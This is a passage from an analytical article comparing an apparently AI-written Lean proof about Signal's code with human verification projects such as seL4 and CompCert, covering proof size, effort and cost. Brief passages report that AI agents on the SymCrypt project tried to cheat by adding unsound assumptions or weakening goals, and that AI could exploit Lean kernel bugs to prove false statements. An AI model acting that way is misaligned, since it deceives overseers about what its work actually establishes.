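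Reasoning about memory was also difficult. One team member spent more than six months on a verified library for doubly linked lists, a data structure that students learn to program in their first year or two. The solver had to prove that changing one item left all the others unchanged, and it performed poorly on lists of more than a few items.

Even finished proofs could fail for no obvious reason. The solver searches for a proof by rules of thumb, and a harmless change such as renaming a variable could make the search fail. After repeated failures, the team rewrote one part of HACL\* almost entirely, spelling out steps it had left to the solver. It also kept the 2019 version of the solver until 2024. At least one person worked for several years on the system that rebuilt everything and reported what had broken.

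### The three projects side by side

| | seL4 | CompCert | Project Everest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | 2009 | 2009 | 2025 |
| Main result | C code matches its specification | compiled code behaves like its source | correct cryptographic and parsing code, secure TLS and QUIC record layers |
| Size of program | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified | about 5,900 lines of Coq | 135,000 lines of C and assembly in HACL\* alone |
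| Size of proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 42,000 lines of Coq, including the compiler | 1.3 million lines of F\*, including programs |
| Human effort | about 20 person-years | about 3 person-years | no total, 64 named contributors |
| Calendar time | at least 3 years | about 5 years | five-year plan from 2016 |

If DeepMind meant projects like these, "years" fairly describes the calendar time they took. It also fits the human effort on seL4 and CompCert, although seL4 took nearly seven times as many person-years as CompCert.

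All three teams wrote their programs with the proof in mind, an advantage DeepMind's agents lacked. seL4's designers disabled interrupts during most kernel operations so that they had fewer possible sequences of events to consider. The Everest team strongly favored starting from scratch, and its main exception shows why. To match the speed of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, the team adopted OpenSSL's assembly code for one encryption method and verified it as written. That code prepares later blocks of a message while it is still authenticating earlier ones, and it was hard to understand. One team member spent two days convinced that it contained a bug, then found an invariant that proved it correct. The team later wrote a tidier version that needed a third as many lines of proof, and used verified transformations to turn it into the fast one.

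## Comparing the size of the proofs

DeepMind's proof has 6.5 million lines, more than 30 times as many as seL4's 200,000. That ratio doesn't measure the relative strength of the results or difficulty of the problems. Proof length can vary threefold even for the same task, as it did with the Everest team's tidier encryption routine.

### What a line of proof measures

The length of a proof depends first on how many steps its author writes down. Here are two Lean proofs that if a < b, then a + c < b + c:

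```lean
theorem by_hand (a b c : Nat) (h : a < b) : a + c < b + c := by
  induction c with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ n ih => exact Nat.succ_lt_succ ih

theorem automated (a b c : Nat) (h : a < b) : a + c < b + c := by
  omega
```

The first proof uses induction, showing that the claim holds when c is 0 and that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. The second calls `omega`, a program supplied with Lean that solves inequalities of this kind. `omega` works out the steps and passes them to the kernel without writing them in the file. The second proof is a third as long as the first, but the kernel may well have more to check.

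Some projects automate much more of the proving than others. HACL\*, Everest's cryptographic library, uses an automatic solver for most of it and has fewer than two lines of F\* for each line of C and assembly. The seL4 proof is more than ten times as long per line of C.

A proof about machine instructions also needs steps that a proof about source code can leave out, such as showing that a key and a message don't overlap in memory.

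Repetition also affects a proof's length. Suppose a proof needs the same 50-line argument in 1,000 places. A person would prove it once and refer to it by name, which takes about 1,050 lines. Writing it out every time takes 50,000. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, warns that an AI can make proofs larger by failing to introduce definitions that would remove such repetition, and also notes that a proof looks shorter when a shared library already contains the concepts it needs. Somebody would have to analyse the published files to find out how much of DeepMind's proof is repetition.

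### Lines per trusted line, per line of C and per instruction

Chaudhuri and colleagues give both numbers for the first ratio:

6,500,000 lines of proof ÷ 26,000 trusted lines = 250

For every line that people had to get right, the kernel checked 250 others. This shows that human review is feasible. A commenter on Schneier's blog estimated that a paperback novel has roughly 10,000 lines. At that length, the proof would fill 650 paperbacks and the trusted lines would fill fewer than three. The ratio doesn't show whether the trusted lines are correct. A higher ratio isn't always better, either, because the agents could have doubled it to 500 by writing the same proof at twice the length, without making anyone safer.

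Klein and colleagues count about 4,900 lines of Isabelle in seL4's abstract specification, which gives about 41 lines of proof for each line of specification. That count excludes the mathematical description of C, which people also have to trust. If the processor model is likewise excluded from DeepMind's specification, the ratio for DeepMind's proof rises to about 360.

The best-known ratio for seL4 compares the proof with the program:

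200,000 lines of proof ÷ 8,700 lines of C ≈ 23

Counting only the 7,500 verified lines of C, seL4's ratio of proof to code is 27. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites the figure of more than 20 as a reason why so few programmers used proof languages. The ratio is a fair measure of effort when people write the proofs, because they have to work for most of those lines. But it doesn't predict how much proof another program will need. CompCert has about 32,000 lines of correctness proof for 5,900 lines of compiler, a ratio of only 5.4. The seL4 figure also leaves out the later extension of its proofs to the binary, where a line count would miss the solvers' work.

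Antipov's figure of about 140,000 instructions makes a third ratio possible:

6,500,000 lines of proof ÷ 140,000 instructions ≈ 46

For seL4, dividing the 200,000 lines by the 11,736 instructions in the kernel that Sewell and colleagues checked in 2013 gives about 17 lines per instruction. This is the closest of these comparisons because both programs are ARM machine code. DeepMind's program has about 12 times as many instructions, and its proof has 2.7 times as many lines per instruction, which together account for the 32-fold difference in length. So most of the difference comes from the size of the program, and less from the agents writing more lines per instruction than people did.

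The 2.7 figure is only a rough comparison. The line count for seL4 dates from 2009 and the instruction count from 2013, and the comparison again leaves out the solvers' work. The theorems also differ, since DeepMind's include security properties, while the 200,000 lines for seL4 prove only that the code agrees with a specification. Antipov's count may also include the encryption and hash functions, whose code the DeepMind proofs assume is correct. If it does, the agents wrote more than 46 lines for each instruction they verified.

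### The Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines

Ten days after DeepMind's announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero have real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. It has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, nearly three times that of DeepMind's. Alpöge released no paper with the code. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

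Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November, one day after the release.

The first question is whether the Lean statement matches what mathematicians mean. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that allows any natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis needed little examination because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

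Dozens of people reported that the code compiled and that they got the same exported proof file. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules and no errors, and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The code might still prove something other than the advertised statement, for instance if it redefined a term. The community therefore put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and both found an exact match.

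The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including the official kernel and others written by different people in different programming languages. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own correctness.

Together the checks established that the Riemann hypothesis, as stated in Mathlib, is true, but not why it is true. Aaronson writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

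All of these checks except the first would be straightforward to repeat on DeepMind's proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state using a library that many people know well, whereas DeepMind's security goals and definitions take 18,000 lines. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, is a closer comparison. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. DeepMind's experts reviewed all their specifications, but people outside the project have had only a few weeks to do the same.

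### What a long proof costs

The kernel is as reliable on a long proof as on a short one, because it applies the same rules to every step. But a longer proof takes more computing power to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

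The exported Riemann proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. In Sutherland's tests, the checker nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

Neither EconoTimes nor the passages that Schneier quotes give a checking time for the Signal proof. If the time grew in proportion to the number of lines, nanoda would need about ten minutes to check it on the same machine. That estimate could be far off, because one short line can start a long calculation. In the Riemann proof, five modules exceeded the default step limit of another checker, lean4lean, because they made the kernel do heavy computation, but all five passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Proofs about machine code may contain many such calculations, since they deal with the exact bits in registers and memory. Anyone with a large computer could measure the time by running a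 checker on DeepMind's published files.

Length also makes a proof harder to repair. Langley writes that once a proof's statement is correct, in theory "only its existence matters". But Langley also notes that very complicated proofs can make even the checker use vast amounts of memory, and that people have to organise a proof so they can adapt it when the code changes. The seL4 team once spent about a person-year repairing its proof after a change to less than 5% of the code.

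This problem is severe for DeepMind's proof because the proof is about one compiled file. When Signal changes one function, the compiler may use different registers in it and move later functions to new addresses, so a small edit can affect proofs about code that nobody touched. A person could hardly make all those repairs in 6.5 million lines. Langley suggests that with enough automation people may not need to organise proofs so carefully, since language models can redo the work. That seems plausible for a system that wrote the proof in four weeks. Whether redoing the work for every release is affordable depends on the computing cost, which Google has declined to disclose.

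Nobody will understand 6.5 million lines by reading them from beginning to end. Letovsky suggests that an AI-written proof may have an equivalent version that is easier to understand, and that removing repetition is one way to look for it. A shorter version of the Signal proof would help people who have to maintain it or want to adapt it to another protocol, but it would not make the theorems more certain.

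### DeMillo and Lipton's case against unread proofs

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton hold that a proof must be read to serve its purpose. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued against program verification on the grounds that people come to believe theorems through a social process, in which other mathematicians read a proof, criticise it and use its ideas elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, revive this argument against OpenAI, which released 722 AI-written mathematics papers on 6 October. They don't discuss Signal, but their original argument was about software, so it is reasonable to ask whether it holds against DeepMind's proof.

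They begin with definitions. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces says that

corners − edges + faces = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so it fits Euler's formula (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). But the same calculation gives 0 for a solid picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler had ordinary solids without holes in mind, and according to DeMillo and Lipton, mathematicians took another hundred years to define exactly which solids the formula covers. An AI that translates a problem into Lean can make the same kind of mistake and then correctly prove the wrong theorem. Buzzard's figures give this worry some support. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did.

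This argument applies fully to software. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. For DeepMind's proof, the expert review and the two restored bugs reduce but don't eliminate the risk of a faulty specification. But DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that for truly interesting theorems the definitions will never settle and provers will always report failure. The Riemann proof is a clear counterexample, and the seL4 and CompCert teams had finished their proofs by 2009.

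DeMillo and Lipton then list what a reader of an AI-written Lean proof has to trust, including the language model's reasoning, the Lean compiler and the kernel. The model's reasoning doesn't belong on that list, because the kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from. But readers do have to trust the kernel. DeMillo and Lipton report that it accepted invalid AI-generated proofs in 2026, including a widely publicised "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and that nanoda missed the errors too. Such a bug could let somebody "prove" that an insecure program is secure.

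*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a correctness proof meant to guarantee that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. He says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to. Aaronson thinks that, until the remaining issues are fixed, a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use them to prove something false. But he also noted on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had needed retraction.

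All this justifies running several checkers on DeepMind's proof, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the proof. DeMillo and Lipton most fear that one false result could enter a shared library and corrupt everything mathematicians later build on it. That risk is much smaller for the Signal theorems, because they are about one program and few other proofs are likely to depend on them. People who use software without a proof also already have to trust a long chain of tools. Leip (2026) argues in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that proofs about compiled programs dramatically reduce what people have to trust, partly because such proofs don't depend on the compiler.

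Finally, DeMillo and Lipton argue that even a flawless proof is useless if nobody can learn from it. They write that a Lean check conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and none of the understanding that makes mathematics worth doing. Many mathematicians would agree that they most want understanding from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Signal's users mostly need to know that a proof exists. Alice wants to know that Mallory can't read her messages, and she would gain nothing from the proof being elegant. For software, Langley's principle that only the proof's existence matters is therefore the strongest reply to DeMillo and Lipton, although it was published four months before their paper. They nearly concede the point when they write that they don't object to Lean proofs any more than to "long, boring calculations" or tedious case analysis by machine. Much of a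 proof about 140,000 instructions consists of such calculations and case analysis.

Trying to prove things about software can also be useful even if no one reads the result. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

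Part of the objection still holds. A developer about to change libsignal would like to know which conditions its security depends on. The seL4 team knew these conditions for its kernel because its members had to think of more than 150 invariants themselves. DeepMind's agents must have found such conditions too, but those conditions are somewhere in 6.5 million lines that no person wrote.

DeMillo and Lipton end by challenging AI developers to choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. DeepMind could do the same before cryptographers who didn't work on the project. They would need to see only the 18,000 lines of security goals and definitions, not the proof.

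## Comparing time and human effort

DeepMind's four weeks are calendar time. The "years" that expert teams supposedly needed could be calendar time or person-years, and a project that runs AI agents also uses computing time. These three measures can differ widely for the same project. The Double Ratchet proof by Cheval and colleagues took minutes of computing, several person-months of work and more than two years to reach publication.

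For the DeepMind project, only the calendar time is public. Head counts allow a rough estimate of the person-time, but Google has not disclosed the computing time. It must have been large, since 6.5 million lines in 28 days averages about 2.7 lines a second, without counting failed attempts. If a thousand agents had run for all four weeks (the real number is not public), they would have done 4,000 agent-weeks of work, or about 77 agent-years.

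### Twenty person-weeks and twenty person-years

If five people worked full time for four weeks, their effort was

5 people × 4 weeks = 20 person-weeks ≈ 0.4 person-years

AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) compares this figure with the roughly 20 person-years spent on the operating-system kernel seL4. With 52 weeks in a year, the ratio is 52 to 1. But the seL4 team published other figures that are equally reasonable to use. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools, libraries and a mathematical account of C, which leaves 11 for the proof about the kernel itself. The team also expected that verifying another kernel of the same kind would take 6 person-years.

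The number of people at DeepMind is uncertain too, because Chaudhuri and colleagues are nine authors. If all nine worked full time for the four weeks, they put in 36 person-weeks, or about 0.7 person-years. The compiler CompCert, at about 3 person-years, gives much smaller ratios than seL4 does:

| Work by people | Person-years | Ratio with five people at DeepMind | Ratio with nine |
|---|---|---|---|
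| seL4, including tools | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| seL4, this kernel only | 11 | 29 | 16 |
| seL4 team's estimate for a second kernel | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| CompCert in 2009 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

The answer can therefore be anywhere from 4 to 52. The estimate for a second kernel is probably the fairest of the seL4 figures, because it describes a team that already has its tools, as DeepMind's mostly did, but it is only an estimate. The DeepMind figures are also uncertain, since some of the nine may have worked part-time or started before the four weeks began.

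Twenty person-weeks is about four and a half person-months, so DeepMind's researchers may have spent about as much human time as the three people who proved the design of Signal's ratchet secure. In that time, DeepMind proved theorems about compiled code, which the earlier team did not attempt.

### Why these ratios are not speed-ups

A speed-up over human work can't be calculated for DeepMind's proof, because nobody has had people prove the same theorems without AI. The times for seL4 and CompCert can't serve as the comparison, because those teams proved different things about different programs.

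The ratios could be wrong in either direction. DeepMind's program has about 12 times as many machine instructions as seL4, so people might have needed far longer to verify it than they did to verify seL4. But the seL4 team had to invent much of its method, and a team starting today wouldn't.

A direct test would be possible, at least on a small scale, because DeepMind has published its Lean files. Somebody could pick a few dozen theorems at random, ask experienced Lean users to prove them without AI, and record how many hours they need. This would take a few person-months at most and would give better evidence than any ratio in the table.

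### What the four weeks inherited

The DeepMind team could start from much existing work, including Signal's own documents. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues had to reconstruct the protocol from code, but by 2026 Signal had published specifications and corrected the one for PQXDH.

The earlier proofs about the design had also settled difficult questions of definition, such as which combinations of stolen keys a theorem has to exclude. Anyone who writes Signal's security goals in Lean can start from those answers. These papers were probably also in the language models' training data.

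DeepMind's researchers also had the advantage of copying libsignal after Signal had fixed the two bugs that Cheval and colleagues found. If the bugs had still been there, some of the theorems might have been false, and the agents would have lost time trying to prove them. The seL4 team, by contrast, was verifying new software and had to make hundreds of corrections along the way. DeepMind's project found no new vulnerabilities, so its team presumably spent little time on repairs.

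A great deal of work has gone into Lean itself. According to a talk by Lean's developers, Leonardo de Moura started the project in 2013, and more than 750 people have contributed over 270,000 theorems to Mathlib, its mathematics library. If the Lean FRO's 20 engineers work full time, they put as much effort into Lean every year as the entire seL4 proof took.

The AArch64 model probably also predates the four weeks. Other people were already building such models in Lean. The same talk mentions Kraken, a model of x64 processors (the type in most laptops and servers), which began after a Lean hackathon at Google in December 2025.

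Finally, DeepMind already had the agents it needed. 日本時事新聞 reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, the month before the Signal result. It also mentions AlphaProof, a DeepMind system from 2024 that trained itself to prove mathematical statements in Lean. AlphaProof and a second system for geometry together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind had therefore been working on AI-written Lean proofs for more than two years.

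Projects led by people also built on earlier work, and they counted their effort differently. The seL4 total includes work on the team's own tools but not the development of Isabelle. Leroy wrote CompCert in Coq, which already existed, while the Everest team had to develop F\* during the project.

A fair comparison would treat the effort of building tools the same way for both projects. Excluding it gives 11 person-years for seL4 and 0.4 or 0.7 for DeepMind, provided the processor model counts as a tool. Including it would mean adding a share of Gemini's development to the Signal project's total, and there is no sensible way to set that share because Google uses Gemini for so much else. Excluding it is the better choice, but the result then applies only to organisations that already have agents as good as DeepMind's.

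### A borrow checker in 27 working days

Two other AI-assisted projects reported in 2026 are better evidence about speed, because the people involved could judge how long similar work would take, or had taken, without AI.

Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for writing smart contracts (programs that manage digital assets on a blockchain). A borrow checker examines a program before it runs and rejects the program if, for example, one part could delete data while another part still holds a reference to that data. Sergey's proof covers the rules of the language, so it doesn't depend on any particular contract.

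Lean's developers report that the proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. A month has about 21 working days, so the estimate comes to between 105 and 126 days:

105 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.9 and 126 ÷ 27 ≈ 4.7

A factor of four to five is much smaller than 52, but it is better supported because it concerns one theorem and one proof assistant. The talk credits only Sergey, so working days and person-days should be the same. The main weakness is that the five to six months are an expert's guess at how long the work would have taken, based on a job the expert did only once, with help.

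The talk also describes how Sergey divided the work with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus (versions 4.5 and 4.6). A proof of this kind has a separate case for each type of instruction in the language. Each case shows that if the program's data are valid before the instruction runs, they are still valid afterwards. Once a person had worked out a few cases, Claude could fill in many of the others, which followed the same pattern. It also repaired proofs that broke after a change.

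Sergey still had to come up with new strategies, for example for function calls and the weakening lemmas. Function calls took two days because the proof has to connect the facts established about one function's references with what another function does to them. The weakening lemmas state that a fact remains true when more information is added.

It is tempting to apply the factor from the Move project to Signal. If people without AI needed four to five times DeepMind's 20 person-weeks, they would have taken 80 to 100 person-weeks, which is less than two person-years. Scaling up seL4 by the number of instructions gives a completely different answer:

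11 person-years × 12 ≈ 130 person-years

Neither guess is very reliable. Sergey worked alongside an assistant, while DeepMind's agents wrote their proofs largely unattended, so the factor for DeepMind could well be larger. The effort a proof takes also does not necessarily grow in proportion to the size of the program. The two guesses differ about 70-fold, which is a fair indication of how little anyone knows about the time people would have needed.

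### Microsoft's SymCrypt project

Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind Windows, is closer to Signal in subject. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified code for ML-KEM, which Signal also uses, and for several other standard algorithms. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, as it does for Signal Shot. People and agents then work through four stages:

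1. They turn the official standard into a Lean specification. Agents may help to draft it, and experts compare it with the standard, if possible line by line.
2. They survey the Rust code, its tests and its translation into Lean.
3. They write a theorem for every Rust function, with the conditions it needs, but leave all the proofs blank. Reviewers then check the main theorems.
4. Agents fill in the proofs, many of them in parallel.

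Leaving the proofs blank at first saves work, because otherwise a missing condition can turn up halfway through a proof and force everybody to go back. During the last stage, agents may not change the specifications, axioms or code without a person's approval, because Ho and colleagues found that models still try to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or weakening what they have to prove.

Agents wrote about 5,100 theorems, with 125,000 lines of proof for 16,700 lines of Rust. Verification from scratch cost an average of "a few dollars per line of Rust code", though this varied a lot with the algorithm and the model. At three dollars a line, verifying all the code would cost about $50,000.

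One of these proofs shows what agents can do quickly. ML-KEM has to fill an array with 256 pseudo-random numbers, each below 3,329. The program takes three bytes at a time from a long stream, reads them as two numbers between 0 and 4,095, and keeps any that are small enough. Nothing obvious stops an unlucky stream from supplying unsuitable numbers forever. The agent formalised an argument by Barbosa and Schwabe that the loop always ends:

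1. The stream comes from applying a function called Keccak to a 1,600-bit state again and again. Keccak never sends two different states to the same state, and there are only finitely many states, so the sequence must eventually return to its starting point and repeat.
2. The starting state contains 43 suitably placed groups of three zero bytes. Each group gives the number 0 twice, and 0 is below 3,329.
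3. Every full cycle therefore supplies at least 86 usable numbers. Three cycles supply 258, which is enough to fill the array.

A cycle is extremely long, but the theorem only requires that the loop eventually end. The agent produced a 1,400-line proof in less than an hour. Two people had already published the argument, so the agent did not have to invent it.

Ho and colleagues also timed three models on seven hard proofs, each of which they thought would take a person hours and hundreds of lines. Only Anthropic's Opus 5 finished all seven, each in a single session. It was about 2.8 times as fast as the same company's Opus 4.8 and cost about 40% as much. The averages count only successful runs, which may make the models that failed on some proofs look faster and cheaper than they are. The test shows that the models are improving fast, but it doesn't measure their speed-up over human work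 because nobody timed a person on the same proofs.

According to the paper, the team initially took about six months to verify the NTT layer of ML-KEM, the part that multiplies polynomials quickly. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to specify, program and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people needed a few days to review the result.

Ho and colleagues decline to turn this into a productivity figure because their tools and agents changed so much during the project. Their caution is justified, since Aeneas improved, the people gained experience, and proofs of later algorithms could reuse earlier ones. The proof of the signature algorithm ML-DSA, for example, reuses a general form of the termination proof. AI probably accounts for a large part of the improvement, but the two times don't show how large.

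The results are also narrower than DeepMind's. They show that the code computes what the standards prescribe and never panics, but they don't model an attacker. A reader has to trust the Rust compiler, Aeneas and the Lean command `native_decide`, which DeepMind bans. The proofs leave out timing attacks, which Microsoft looks for with other tools. Over 40% of the Rust code is experimental and isn't in the version of SymCrypt that Microsoft distributes. An agent wrote the experimental ML-DSA code, whereas DeepMind's agents had to work with code that Signal's programmers had written.

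Google won't disclose what the agents cost, but the SymCrypt costs allow a very rough guess. At $50,000 for 125,000 lines, each line of proof costs 40 cents, so 6.5 million lines would cost $2.6 million. This could easily be several times too high or too low. Proofs about machine code may contain many cheap, repetitive lines, and Google doesn't pay the retail price for its own models. But if the guess is anywhere near right, the agents cost far more than a month's pay for five researchers, and the computing costs offset much of the saving in human labour.

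### The work that stayed with people

The division of labour between people and AI was changing during 2026. In May, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, reported on eight pieces of cryptographic code used with the Ethereum blockchain. Two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, did well at simple arithmetic and at following a program through its branches. People still had to design the specifications, choose the mathematical concepts and find the loop invariants. The evidence was thin, as Klaus and colleagues acknowledge, consisting of two theorems that Aleph proved and some informal experiments.

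By September, agents on the SymCrypt project were writing loop invariants themselves. DeepMind's provers must have found invariants too, since they worked without the kind of human guidance the specification agent had. Automating this step may save the most human effort, because invariants took up most of the work on seL4's design proof.

At DeepMind, people still chose what to prove, reviewed every specification and judged the passages the agents flagged. Nobody outside the company can measure how much of the project's time this took, because DeepMind hasn't published hours for each task. The trusted lines make up only 0.4% of the Lean code, but line counts don't measure human time. If agents wrote all the proofs, people could have spent most of their hours on specification and review.

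Five people working 20 days each have 100 person-days. To read all 26,000 trusted lines once between them, each would have to read 260 lines a day, which leaves time to think about each definition. If the flagged one percent means 65,000 lines of proof, the total rises to 91,000 lines, or 910 per person per day, which is probably too many to read carefully. In that case, the experts likely reviewed the specifications before the four weeks began, had help from the other authors, or read the flagged passages quickly.

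SymCrypt provides a slightly better measurement, a few days of human review for each new algorithm. But those reviewers had an easier job, because SymCrypt's essential specifications have only about 2,800 lines and most of them follow official standards that a person can compare with the Lean text. No official standard defines post-compromise security for Signal, so DeepMind's reviewers had to judge whether each definition expressed the right idea.

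### Where "years" is accurate

Large projects in which people verified a whole kernel or compiler did take "years", both by the calendar and in person-years. DeepMind may well have had such projects in mind. Klaus and colleagues also cite the "many person-years of effort" behind seL4 and CompCert to explain why verification used to be so expensive.

The word is wrong for proofs about Signal's design, unless it refers to publication dates, because the reported working times are all well under a person-year. There is too little information to decide whether it is right for earlier proofs about code that implements Signal's protocol. No working time was reported for LibSignal\*, DY\* or the SPQR proofs, and their publication dates show only when the work was finished.

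Nobody seems to have done the full job before DeepMind's agents did, so there is no human time to compare with theirs. According to 日本時事新聞, Signal's Ehren Kret said that earlier verification had to keep its scope small, which suggests that people limited the effort by proving less. "Years" is therefore an estimate of how long the full job would have taken people. The estimate is believable, since the Everest team never finished its comparable proof for the TLS handshake.
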